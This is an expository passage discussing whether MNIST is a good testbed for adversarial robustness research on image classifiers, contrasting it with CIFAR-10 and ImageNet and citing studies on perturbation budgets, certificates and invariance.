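Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples in general, because its pixels are nearly black or white and its classes are well separated. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already warned that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks. Rounding pixel values works well on MNIST, for example, but ImageNet has no known defence as simple. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that three architectures were more robust when trained on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 at almost every stage of training.

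Conclusions about robustness to corruption can even reverse from one dataset to another. Adversarial training lowers average accuracy on MNIST-C, but Mu and Gilmer note that it greatly improves accuracy on the corresponding corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 images may also be too small, since *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) found that corruption tests on 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

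The case for MNIST is that it allows experiments that are impractical on other datasets. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because no other image dataset had models robust enough for the conflict with human labels to appear. They expect the conflict to appear in photographs as defences improve, and cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below that, although Fort argues that even this budget sometimes changes what people see. Pavlovic and colleagues defend simple digits as a controlled setting without the complications of natural images. MNIST is also still used for teaching and illustration. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, demonstrates the fast gradient sign method and PGD on it.

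Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even "toy" problems such as robustness to norm-bounded perturbations remain "largely unsolved" after a decade, while the field has moved on to language models, where success is harder to define and measure. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal, narrow problems on which researchers can measure progress. "Largely unsolved" is a fair description of their example of a simple threat model, a change of 8/255, which is the usual budget for small photographs. It fits MNIST less well at a budget of 0.1, where nearly every test digit has a robustness certificate.

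Rando and colleagues also describe robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. The invariance results limit this claim to balls in which the correct class never changes. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4 on MNIST, the condition isn't desirable, because a classifier that met it would misclassify most of the hand-edited digits.
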